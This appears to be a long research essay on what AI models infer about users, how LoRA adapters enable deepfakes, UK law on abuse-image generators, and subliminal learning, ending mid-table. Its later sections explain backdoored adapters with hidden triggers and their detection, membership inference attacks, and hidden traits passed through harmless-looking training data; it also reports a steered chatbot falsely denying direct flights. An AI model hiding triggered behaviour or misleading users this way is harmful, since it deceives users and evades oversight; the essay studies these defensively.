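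In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open-weight chatbot. They had no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to simulate users with each trait, generating between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations per trait. They added an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to each conversation and trained the probes on the 5,120 activations at the message's last token. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

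For steering, they trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message. They wrote 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on that trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered once towards each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which group, and was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the chatbot listed direct flights to Hawaii before steering, but claimed there were none after being steered towards low status.

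This is good evidence that these directions can change answers, but weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary conversations, where the activations may never shift as far as the researchers pushed them.

### What the user's words already reveal

Chen and colleagues took the high accuracies as evidence that the chatbot has an internal "user model". Accuracy also generally rose in later layers, which they took to suggest that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But the activations at the last token start with information about that token alone, and later layers add information from the rest of the conversation. Accuracy would therefore rise even if the model were only collecting telltale words.

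Garg tested how well wording alone reveals which group a user belongs to by training a classifier, without a language model, on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. Its inputs were counts of single words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters, with less weight on those that appear in many conversations. If users aged over 64 often wrote "my grandchildren", for example, the classifier could learn to put anyone who used the phrase in that group.

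| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published probe on activations | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Word and letter counts, whole conversation | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Word and letter counts, user's messages only | 98% | 91% | 98% | 95% |
| Counts, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's | 88% | 76% | not tested | 90% |
| Always guessing the largest group | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

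Every published score in the top row is within the margin of error of the score for counting words in the whole conversation. The probes that Chen and colleagues used for steering scored slightly below the word counts. The bottom rows also show that the classifier partly learned the writing style of the model playing the user, since it did worse on users played by a different model.

The published accuracies therefore cannot show whether the chatbot represents its user's traits, because a plain record of the user's wording would score as well. The role-played users were told to reveal the trait, so their wording gave a probe almost no room to do better. A fair test would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the trait. Garg's comparison does not undermine the steering results, since counting words cannot explain why the flights disappeared.

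Chen and colleagues tested their probes on 19 real people, who chatted with the system about clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the probes were right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education. Guessing "a college-educated woman aged 18 to 64" every time would have scored at least 82%, because all 19 had college degrees, 11 were women and at least 17 were between 18 and 64.

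Even a probe that outperforms a word-count baseline shows only that the information is available in the model's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with wav2vec2, a speech model. A probe of its activations identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores are not on a common scale, so they do not show that the speaker's identity shapes the activations more than the sounds do. This limit matters little if the harm is theft, because a thief who steals the activations only needs to be able to read the speaker's identity from them, but it matters to an auditor looking for bias, who needs to know whether the information affects the model's output.

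Garg's result also shows that protecting the activations but not the chat log would have achieved very little in this dataset. By the data-processing inequality, activations computed from a conversation cannot reveal more about the user than the conversation and the model together do. Here the conversation alone was enough, even for an observer who could only count words.

### Using the model's own answers as labels

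*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* avoids role-played users by changing what the probe has to predict. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, wanted to know what a model assumes about a user, whether or not the assumption is true. They took about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get round safety training, and trained on most of them as follows:

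1. Show the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. Record the probability it gives each option, averaged over several wordings and orders.
2. Ask a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation.
3. Take the first copy's activations at the end of the conversation and compress them to 128 numbers, the user vector. Convert this vector back to full size and add it to the second copy's activations.
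4. Adjust the two conversions until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the first.

If h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two copies, and the matrices A and B do the compressing and expanding, the second copy continues from

h₂′ = h₂ + BAh₁

The second copy never receives the conversation, so all its information about that user comes from the 128 numbers. The questions covered 13 traits, including demographic ones such as gender and continent, and attitudes such as trust in AI.

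To steer a trait, Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors for each of two groups, such as low and high income, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations. They compared this with the same method on raw activations and with random directions, using the best steering strength for each. The table shows how often steering changed the model's answer about the user.

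| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison favours the user vector because B was trained to change the answers to these same questions, and the raw activations were not. The result shows that training can find an effective way to change the model's answers, but not that the model keeps its assumptions in one compact place. The effects extend beyond these questions. In published examples, steering also changed the hero of a story and a film recommendation, and Holmov and colleagues found that refusals depend partly on the intent the model infers.

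Steering is also imprecise. In Llama, steering one trait changed the answers about the other 12 traits 37% of the time on average. If Anna used a control to correct a chatbot's estimate of her income, she might also change its estimates of her education or politics.

The labels are the model's own answers, so these figures don't measure how often the model is right about people. The answers also sometimes changed with the wording and order of the options, and between 72% and 78% of the versions agreed with the most common answer.

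Holmov and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, in which researchers put an announcement in front of an unrelated request. In one of their prompts, the user mentions having little money and then asks why people must file income tax returns. For Llama, probes trained on such prompts had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on the collected conversations and prompts, where chance was about 0.34. The other two models showed almost the same drop.

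Part of the drop may come from the labels, which are taken from the announcements in one test and from the model's answers in the other. But probes trained on the model's answers scored 0.70 on the collected texts and 0.72 on the announcements, so the labels are unlikely to explain all of it. Probes trained on announcements seem to learn mainly to recognise announcements, so they are a poor guide to what a model infers about Anna, who never states her income.

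### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only the traits that a researcher thought to look for. Newer tools can find others because they describe activations in ordinary language. In LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples with known answers. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a model's assumptions about its user. One such assumption is that the user is paranoid, which might lead a chatbot to reinforce unfounded fears. The paper's decoder did better than asking the model directly, and the decoder's readings predicted how the model would behave after edits to the model's activations.

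A question can put an answer into the decoder's mouth, however. If a researcher asks whether the activations represent the user as Russian, the decoder may just give a plausible reply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. At the AI company Anthropic, they trained two language models together. One turns a list of activations h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into a list ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

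‖h − ĥ‖²

The text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activations. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The formula does not reward text for being readable or truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got readable text by first training both models on summaries of ordinary text and penalising drift from that starting point.

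The tool helped researchers investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. The word "vodka" in the prompt did not seem to be the cause, because the explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, which could teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues.

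The explanations also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They could check these claims against the text, but not claims about what the model assumes, so the error rate for those is unknown.

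A small pilot suggests that the tool may correctly signal that a person's nationality is relevant but name the wrong country. In *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in Spanish and English with one subtle Colombian clue, and matching prompts with none. At the end of the prompt, the explanations mentioned some nationality for seven of nine prompts with the clue and two of ten without it. Only one of the seven named Colombia. Elsewhere in the pilot, the tool substituted Spain, Turkey or Canada. The sample is far too small to give a reliable error rate, but the pattern fits the larger study.

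Anyone can now try the tool on Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public website that runs it on two open-weight models. The site includes "Inferring Country" among its ready-made examples and warns that explanations can be wrong. For now, the computation required limits large-scale use. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only a few thousand multiplications, so a company could run one on every message it receives.

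### People the model already knows

What a model represents about a person can come from its training data as well as from the user's messages. If a prompt names somebody who appears in that data, the model may add facts that the prompt does not contain. Researchers use the term "feature" for a direction in the model's activations that stands for a recognisable concept. A feature can concern a particular person or something the model has learned about them.

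Garg re-examined an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of historical figures and trained probes to predict when each person lived. The score was R², the share of the variation in dates that the predictions explain. Spelling alone gave 0.60, since names go in and out of fashion. Probes on the activations scored 0.79 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.83 for the 70-billion-weight one. To see how much the model added, Garg calculated the share of the remaining gap that each probe closed:

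(probe score − spelling score) / (1 − spelling score)

This ratio is 0.23 / 0.40, or about 58%, for the larger model and 46% for the smaller one. Much of what the probes detected was therefore knowledge about the people named, or at least information that could not be inferred from the spelling of their names.

Controls on source data that cover only the prompt would miss part of the source here. Deleting Anna's conversation, for example, would not remove a fact about her that the model had learned from a news story. But dates for historical figures are an easy case. They are weak evidence about whether a probe could read a private person's health or religion from her name, because training data may never mention her, or may mention dozens of people who share her name.

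### Showing people what a chatbot assumes

Chen and colleagues built their probes into a dashboard beside the chat window. It showed the system's current estimate of each of the four traits, with a confidence percentage, and let users change the estimate and see a new answer. The 19 participants rated their desire to see the estimates at an average of 6.1 out of 7. Even wrong estimates often helped explain the chatbot's behavior. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the system had classified him as a woman.

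Nearly half the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got eight days after setting his status to low. Three reported more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. These are anecdotes from a highly educated group, but they show a kind of bias that users would struggle to notice without the controls, since they normally see only their own answers. Asking the chatbot what it assumes may not help. Potes Velasco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti in which models refused more than 98% of direct questions about demographics, yet inferred traits still affected their answers.

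The same dashboard made five participants uncomfortable. Seven worried about privacy, some because an advertiser might want the guesses. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, argues that many people would prefer a chatbot not to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs, and that a detailed picture of a user would also help a deceptive system manipulate them. Holmov and colleagues warn that others could misuse their method to profile users, and say that nobody should base decisions about individuals on the vectors.

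Bias audits can avoid most of this risk because an auditor can write test questions, steer the model towards low and high income, and compare the answers, without inferring traits from any real person's messages. The dashboard still carries the risk, since it has to analyse Anna's own conversation to show her what the system assumes about her. If it included health, it would create the kind of label she might least want anyone to have. A reasonable compromise is to run the probes only when she asks, show her the result and keep no copy.

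Probes add less danger when the company already has the conversation, because an ordinary language model can guess traits from the text. In that case, probes mainly reduce the computation needed. They add more danger when somebody gets activations without the text, for example from a leaked cache, or when the activations encode a trait that the text barely reveals.

### When nobody stores the activations

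Activations usually disappear once the model finishes its reply, so a limit on how long they can be kept would usually have no effect. A service may cache some to speed up the next reply, but deleting those would do little for Anna if the service kept her messages. Anyone with the messages and the model's weights can recompute the activations, so deleting the chat log would be more effective.

But a temporary state can do harm before it disappears. If the chatbot treats Anna as poor and tells her that there are no direct flights, she is still misinformed after the state is deleted. Facebook's short-lived face signatures, by contrast, led to no decision about Clayton Zellmer. Rights to see and erase stored data do not help with harm like Anna's. A regulator would do better to send the same question with different hints about the user and check whether the facts in the answers change.

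It makes more sense to restrict what the model uses a trait for than to forbid it from representing the trait at all. When Anna asks about running on insulin, the model needs to take her diabetes into account to answer safely. It could be allowed to use her diabetes for the training plan but not for, say, an insurance quote. Removing a trait cleanly may also be impossible, because steering one trait often changed others.

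The model's internal state needs its own control once somebody reads it out or saves it. If a company runs a diabetes probe on Anna's chat and records the result, it has added an inferred trait to her user profile, whether or not the probe is right. The fact that the activations were temporary doesn't excuse this. Safety monitors that read activations also produce records about users, so their operators need limits on what they look for and how long they keep the results.

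A saved user vector would need the same treatment as a written profile. Holmov and colleagues suggest studying whether their user vector could serve as a chatbot's lasting, editable memory. At 16 bits per number it would take up 256 bytes, and it could remain after the messages it came from were deleted. It might also stay readable after a change of model. The researchers converted vectors from one model to another, using conversations on which the two models disagreed. A probe on the second model recovered the first model's assumption 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random conversion. A company that promises to delete Anna's chats should therefore delete the vector too.

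## Fine-tuned adapters as the harmful object

A saved user vector records what a model assumed about Anna. The danger of an adapter trained on her holiday pictures is different, because someone can use it to make fake images of her.

### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix W multiplies the list of numbers entering a layer to produce the list that leaves it. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone, trains two thin matrices called B and A, and adds their product:

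W′ = W + BA

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. The product BA is the same size as W, but it can combine only eight simple patterns of change.

A rank-1 adapter has a single pattern, so whatever the input, it adds some multiple of the same vector to the layer's output. Suppose a layer takes in three numbers and outputs three, B is the column (1, 0, 2) and A is the row (3, 1, 0). Their product BA has the rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0), so six stored numbers determine nine weight changes. A sets how strongly the adapter reacts to an input, and B sets what it adds to the output. For the input (1, 1, 1), the reaction is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, and the adapter adds 4 × (1, 0, 2) = (4, 0, 8).

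Such a narrow change can be enough to teach a generator one new face, because the base model can already draw people, clothes and rooms. It also needs much less hardware. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model with seven billion weights, where fine-tuning all of them takes 60 gigabytes of graphics memory and LoRA takes 16.

### Small files that anyone can share

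A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse prompts and block outputs. If it releases the weights instead, it can no longer see what people do with them. Adapters made this problem worse because they are often only a few megabytes, so people can share them easily, and anyone with the same base model can use them. One file can also produce any number of images, so a victim who gets every image removed is still exposed to new ones.

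Buyers seem to value being able to reuse an adapter and pass it on. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the "bounties" that users of Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, offer for work they want done. Most bounties were for LoRA adapters rather than single pictures.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of Oxford counted the models of real people on Civitai. They collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with a total of 14.9 million downloads, and 80% of the models carried the LoRA tag.

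They also sorted by hand 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts AI models of all kinds. In this sample, 2,083 models were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women. The proportion is probably similar in the full set of 34,439, where 97 of the 100 most downloaded models also depicted women.

The count doesn't show how many of these models people used to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Its rules dealt mainly with the pictures on a model's page, so a model with innocent sample pictures could stay up regardless of what users made with it.

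Some of the people depicted were barely public figures. More than 1,000 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one target had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Many uploaders said that they had used as few as 20 photographs, which is less than most people's holiday albums contain. Public sites may also be a poor guide to who is at risk. Cui, Wu and Zhang studied requests for fake nudes on the forum 4chan and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, up from 4.7% in earlier studies, according to Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.)

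### After the hosting site tightened its rules

Civitai introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, later searched eight hosting sites for models advertised for harmful purposes. They found 935 models of real people, although by then all seven sites with published policies, including Civitai, prohibited or restricted such models. This total cannot be compared with the Oxford count, because the researchers searched by keyword instead of using the "Celebrity" tag and counted each version and copy separately.

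On 24 April, the day after the change, a large batch of Civitai's harmful models appeared on an archive site that has no content policy. Every harmful model that Wang and colleagues found on the archive was a copy from somewhere else, so the archive may have copied them in bulk, although Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration. Civitai had removed 997 of the 8,318 harmful models that the archive listed, but people could still get those 997 through the archive.

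New harmful uploads to Civitai itself hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence about deepfakes, since only about 4% of the models in the study depicted real people and most of the others were for sexual images or copyrighted characters. The archive is better evidence of a more general problem, that a site can delete only its own copy of an adapter. Wang and colleagues suggest that sites share lists of the files they remove. Platforms already share perceptual hashes of known abuse images in this way.

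### Banning the tool

In the UK, it was already a crime to make, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. Possessing a model tuned to make them was not a crime, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports such material, had found a web page linking to tuned models of 128 named victims.

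Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool (a "thing" in the Act's wording) for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. The offence applies in England and Wales, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The definition is wide enough to cover an adapter, a complete set of weights or a website that runs a model for customers. Prosecutors do not have to show that the thing has produced an image, that its maker trained it on illegal pictures, or that its weights contain a copy of any picture.

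The Act provides several defences:

- A person who received the generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A person who possessed or supplied it has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. This does not apply to making or adapting one.
- People preventing or investigating crime have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and people working for Ofcom on online safety.
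- Internet companies are not liable for merely transmitting a generator. A company that hosts one for a user is not liable if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it does.

The rule for hosts gives them a strong reason to act on reports but much less reason to search for generators themselves, although they have separate duties under the Online Safety Act.

Section 72 did not come into force at Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The official text still marked it as prospective in July, meaning it had no commencement date. Mai and colleagues wrote in November that they knew of no prosecutions for this offence or similar American ones.

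A parallel offence covers generators of intimate images of adults, and this is the one that might help Anna. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the offence as aimed partly at "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary picture of a person into a fake nude. Both offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

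### Proving what a generator is for

The child abuse offence depends on what someone made or adapted a tool for. Many general-purpose image models can produce illegal images, and an offence based on capability alone could criminalise their developers and millions of users. The Home Office says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is meant for people who optimise models for abuse.

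A generator's purpose is harder to prove than its capability. Mai and colleagues imagine investigators who seize a device containing a generator but no prompts or pictures. The generator's file name, an advertisement for it or the forum where it circulated might show what it was for. Without such evidence, an expert would have to show that the generator is specialised for abuse, and nobody has settled how much specialisation a court should require.

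American states apply different tests to tools that can make abusive images. Texas prohibits developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child abuse images, but sole intent could be difficult to prove against someone who claims a second purpose. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such images. Minnesota forbids operators of websites and software from letting users nudify identifiable people, regardless of the operator's intent, but exempts tools that require substantial individual skill from the user.

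An adapter trained on Anna's holiday pictures could be a difficult case under any test of purpose. It may teach the model only her face, while the ability to draw nudes comes from the base model. Her sister could train an almost identical adapter to make birthday cards, so a court would probably need to know what its maker had said about the adapter or done with it.

### Reading an adapter's subject from its weights

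To find harmful adapters, hosting sites usually rely on names, tags, sample pictures and user reports. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 image adapters on one large site. Only 21% came with detailed training records, and uploaders can write anything in a description. A site could run a suspect adapter to see what it draws, but that might create an illegal image and expose a moderator to it.

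The team, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for evidence in the weights instead. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength. Each pattern has an input direction, which determines when it acts, and an output direction, which is what it adds. The output direction of the strongest pattern is called the leading left singular vector.

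In the rank-1 example above, the only pattern adds multiples of (1, 0, 2). Scaling this vector to length 1 gives the leading left singular vector, (0.45, 0, 0.89). Doubling every number in the adapter would make the pattern stronger without changing its direction. If someone trained the adapter to draw a particular subject, this direction should reflect that subject, because it is the adapter's main contribution to the picture.

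For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image generator, Africa and colleagues took this vector from each of the 16 layers where the prompt guides the picture. They joined the 16 vectors into one list of 12,480 numbers and trained a simple classifier on these lists. The method never runs the image generator, so it needs no prompt and produces no pictures.

The researchers could not lawfully train adapters on abuse images, so they trained 957 on harmless subjects. Of these, 300 learned synthetic faces that looked like children, youths or adults, and 300 each learned a genus of living things, such as a genus of woodpeckers. The rest learned birds, scenes, objects, textures or types of land seen from above. The researchers varied the rank and other training settings at random so that the classifier could not use them as clues.

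The classifier distinguished each of the seven categories from the rest with an average AUC of 0.976. Shuffling the labels as a check lowered this to 0.50, the score expected from guessing. On the faces alone, a classifier separated the three age groups with an AUC of 0.993.

The result for age is more convincing than the one for subjects. Most categories came from separate collections of pictures, so a classifier could partly have learned to recognise the collections. To test this, Africa and colleagues trained a bird detector on birds from one collection and tested it on birds from another. Its AUC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the training collection, compared with 0.957 when they mixed the two. The detector had clearly learned something about birds, but the drop suggests it had also learned something about the collections. All the faces came from one dataset, so this problem does not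 affect the age result.

A useful screening tool must also ignore irrelevant adapters. The researchers applied the age detector to 627 adapters of birds, textures and other unrelated subjects, and its confidence in any age group never exceeded 70%. But a detector with a false-alarm rate of almost one in 200 could still produce no false alarms in a sample of 627. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 of the 63,288 adapters on the hosting site.

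The detector's main limitation is that it has never been tried on an abuse adapter. It identifies adapters trained on children's faces, which could include one a grandparent made to illustrate a story. An abuse adapter combines children with sexual content, and nobody knows whether that combination leaves the same trace. The detector's score rose steadily with the share of children's faces in a mixed training set, but that test also used only harmless pictures. For now, a flag from such a tool could justify an investigation but would be poor evidence of a crime.

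The new Act may eventually allow a proper test, because it lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce abuse images. In November, however, Mai and colleagues reported that this defence was not yet operational. They also want research on when results from lawful substitutes apply to real abuse material.

A tool for recognising categories would not help Anna, who would need to show that an adapter depicts her in particular. A site could generate sample pictures and compare them with her photograph, but doing so might create new intimate images of her. Mai and colleagues suggest comparing her photograph directly with the weights. Some researchers have partly reconstructed a person's training pictures from an adapter alone, so such a comparison may be possible, but no site can yet rely on it.

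### Finding hidden behaviour

Adapters for language models can also be harmful because they contain a backdoor. A backdoored adapter behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt, so testers who do not know the trigger may never see the hidden behaviour. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of backdoors without running the model.

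Their method measures the shape of an adapter's changes without regard to their subject matter. It takes four matrices from one layer and calculates five statistics for each, giving 20 numbers per adapter. One statistic is the strongest pattern's share of the total strength. In a matrix with three patterns, that share is 80% if their strengths are 8, 1 and 1, and 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the changes in fewer patterns.

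For each of three model families, the researchers trained a detector on 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all 100 correctly in all three families. This is impressive for a method that uses no information about the trigger, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers had made all the adapters themselves, and the test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones. With only 50 clean adapters per family, a perfect score is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, which would be far too high for a large hosting site. The researchers also assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector.

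### What an adapter reveals about its training data

An adapter can also disclose information about its source data. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on its patients' messages and publishes the adapter for other clinics to use. Ran and colleagues tried 15 membership inference attacks on LoRA adapters for three language models, including Llama-2, to test whether such attacks fail on LoRA, as some researchers had concluded because it trains so few numbers.

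The best attacks use something that every user of an adapter already has, the public base model. It serves as a free example of the model before it saw the private data. In the simplest version, the attacker calculates how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on text x:

score(x) = ℓ_base(x) − ℓ_tuned(x)

Suppose a common sentence has a loss of 1.5 in the base model and 1.4 in the tuned one, while an unusual sentence goes from 3.0 to 2.4. An attacker who looks only at the tuned model would guess that the common sentence is more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data, because its loss is lower. Comparing the two models would lead the attacker to pick the unusual sentence, whose loss fell by 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the common one.

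On Llama-2 adapters trained on 8,000 medical exam questions, the strongest attack had an AUC of 0.689 without the base model and 0.775 with it. This attack focuses on the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. The simple loss comparison had an AUC of only 0.609. The best attacks reached 0.765 on news articles and 0.721 on chatbot conversations.

These adapters were trained for three passes over their data. After ten passes, the best AUC approached 1.0 in some cases. If a clinic trained an adapter on few records for many passes, the adapter could therefore reveal nearly all the patients in its training data. Ran and colleagues measured success by AUC, which summarizes results across all records, so a few patients could be at higher risk than these figures suggest.

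They also tried four defences on Llama-2. The table gives the results for news articles.

| Defence | Best attack's AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | None |
| Weight decay (penalising large weights) | 0.763–0.766 | Almost none |
| Dropout (switching off 95% of the adapter's units at random in each training step) | About 0.61 | Small |
| Leaving two types of layer untrained | 0.620 | Small, but larger on medical questions |
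| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.539 | Worse predictions and 31 times the training time |

Dropout seems to be the best compromise, though it leaves some risk. Differential privacy made every attack little better than guessing, but at an ε of 10 the evidence for that protection comes from experiments rather than the formal guarantee. Calling differential privacy impractical, as Ran and colleagues do, seems too strong for a clinic, since training on the medical questions took only 11 times as long and adapters are small. The loss of accuracy would probably matter more than the extra training time.

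The same leak could help the police, because showing that an adapter was trained on known abuse images would be evidence of its purpose. Mai and colleagues note that membership inference works better on small, overfitted adapters, and that adapters made for abuse are often of this kind. But they do not yet consider the methods reliable enough for criminal cases, and the police would need to know which images to look for.

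### Illegal pictures and lawful ones

The case for controlling source data is strongest when the data is itself illegal. The ban on possessing child abuse images protects the children in them, and it applies before anyone trains a model. It also lets the police prosecute someone whose adapter they cannot yet interpret. But an adapter trained on such images still works after its maker has deleted them, so a separate offence for adapters is useful. The ban also misses some adapters. The Home Office reports that offenders train models on "the likeness of a specific child" as well as on abuse images, and that likeness could come from ordinary family photographs.

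The pictures used to train an adapter on an adult are usually lawful. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of specific social-media creators that were described as trained on pictures from the creators' own accounts. No reasonable law would ban Anna's holiday album, and a rule against misusing it would be hard to enforce before an adapter appeared. Making the album private might deter a stranger, but 20 pictures are few enough that a former partner or classmate may already have them.

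Hosting sites could inspect the data used to train adapters, but they seldom see it. Of the 23,947 harmful models that Wang and colleagues found, only 26 had their training data listed in the field provided for it. A site that wants to prevent harm therefore has to examine the adapter itself or question the uploader.

A site has to ask whether Anna consented because it cannot tell from the adapter's weights. An actor might license an adapter of her own face to a film studio, and a stranger could make almost the same file without asking her. Hawkins and colleagues propose that sites require evidence of consent before hosting any model of a real person. This requirement would not cover adapters that people exchange privately. On public sites, it would protect someone like Anna without anyone having to prove that the adapter's maker intended sexual images, and a site could adopt it before the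 detection tools are ready.

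## Training data that looks harmless

Hosting sites rarely see the data used to train an adapter, but they might not learn much from reading it. In several recent experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on text that a reviewer would probably have approved, and the models changed in ways that a reader would not have expected from the text.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait that the output never mentions. The usual experiment has four steps, as described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026):

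1. Give one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as more numbers to continue a list.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on these requests and the teacher's answers.
4. Ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

Before the third step, the researchers delete every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Even so, the student often names cats more than it did before. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues also asked language models to find the hidden trait in the data, and that none of their methods could identify it.

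*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler version with an image classifier. The teacher has two sets of outputs that share the same earlier layers. One set learns to recognise handwritten digits. The other, the "ghost" outputs, receives no training and changes only because the shared layers change. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns to copy the ghost outputs on random noise. The student becomes better at recognising digits, even though its training includes no digit images or labels.

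### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that started from different random weights. A model with only two weights shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose its preference for owls rises by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second, written as o = (2, 1). The number it gives in reply to some prompt changes with the same weights at rates g = (1, −3).

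A developer makes the teacher prefer owls by moving its weights 0.1 × (2, 1) = (0.2, 0.1). As a side effect, the teacher's number changes by 1 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1. The student starts from the original weights and learns to give the lower number. Training moves the student's weights along g, by (−0.01, 0.03), which lowers its number by exactly 0.1 and also changes its preference for owls by 2 × (−0.01) + 1 × 0.03 = +0.01.

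If c is the size of the teacher's step and η the size of the student's, the change in the student's preference is

η · c · (g · o)²

A square cannot be negative, so in this model every such prompt either pushes the student towards owls or has no effect. Suppose another student started from different weights and has g = (1, 3). To lower its number by 0.1, training on the same data moves its weights by (−0.01, −0.03), which reduces its preference for owls by 0.05 instead of increasing it.

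Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for teachers and students with the same starting weights, but it holds only under certain conditions. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether accidental connections like these carry the trait in real language models. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should weaken a meaningful link, such as one where a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that much of the signal has no meaning a reader could find.

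In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the two models had in common. They used small Pythia models with 160 million weights and counted a run as a clear success if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the target animal's probability among those successes.

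| What teacher and student shared | Clear successes | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
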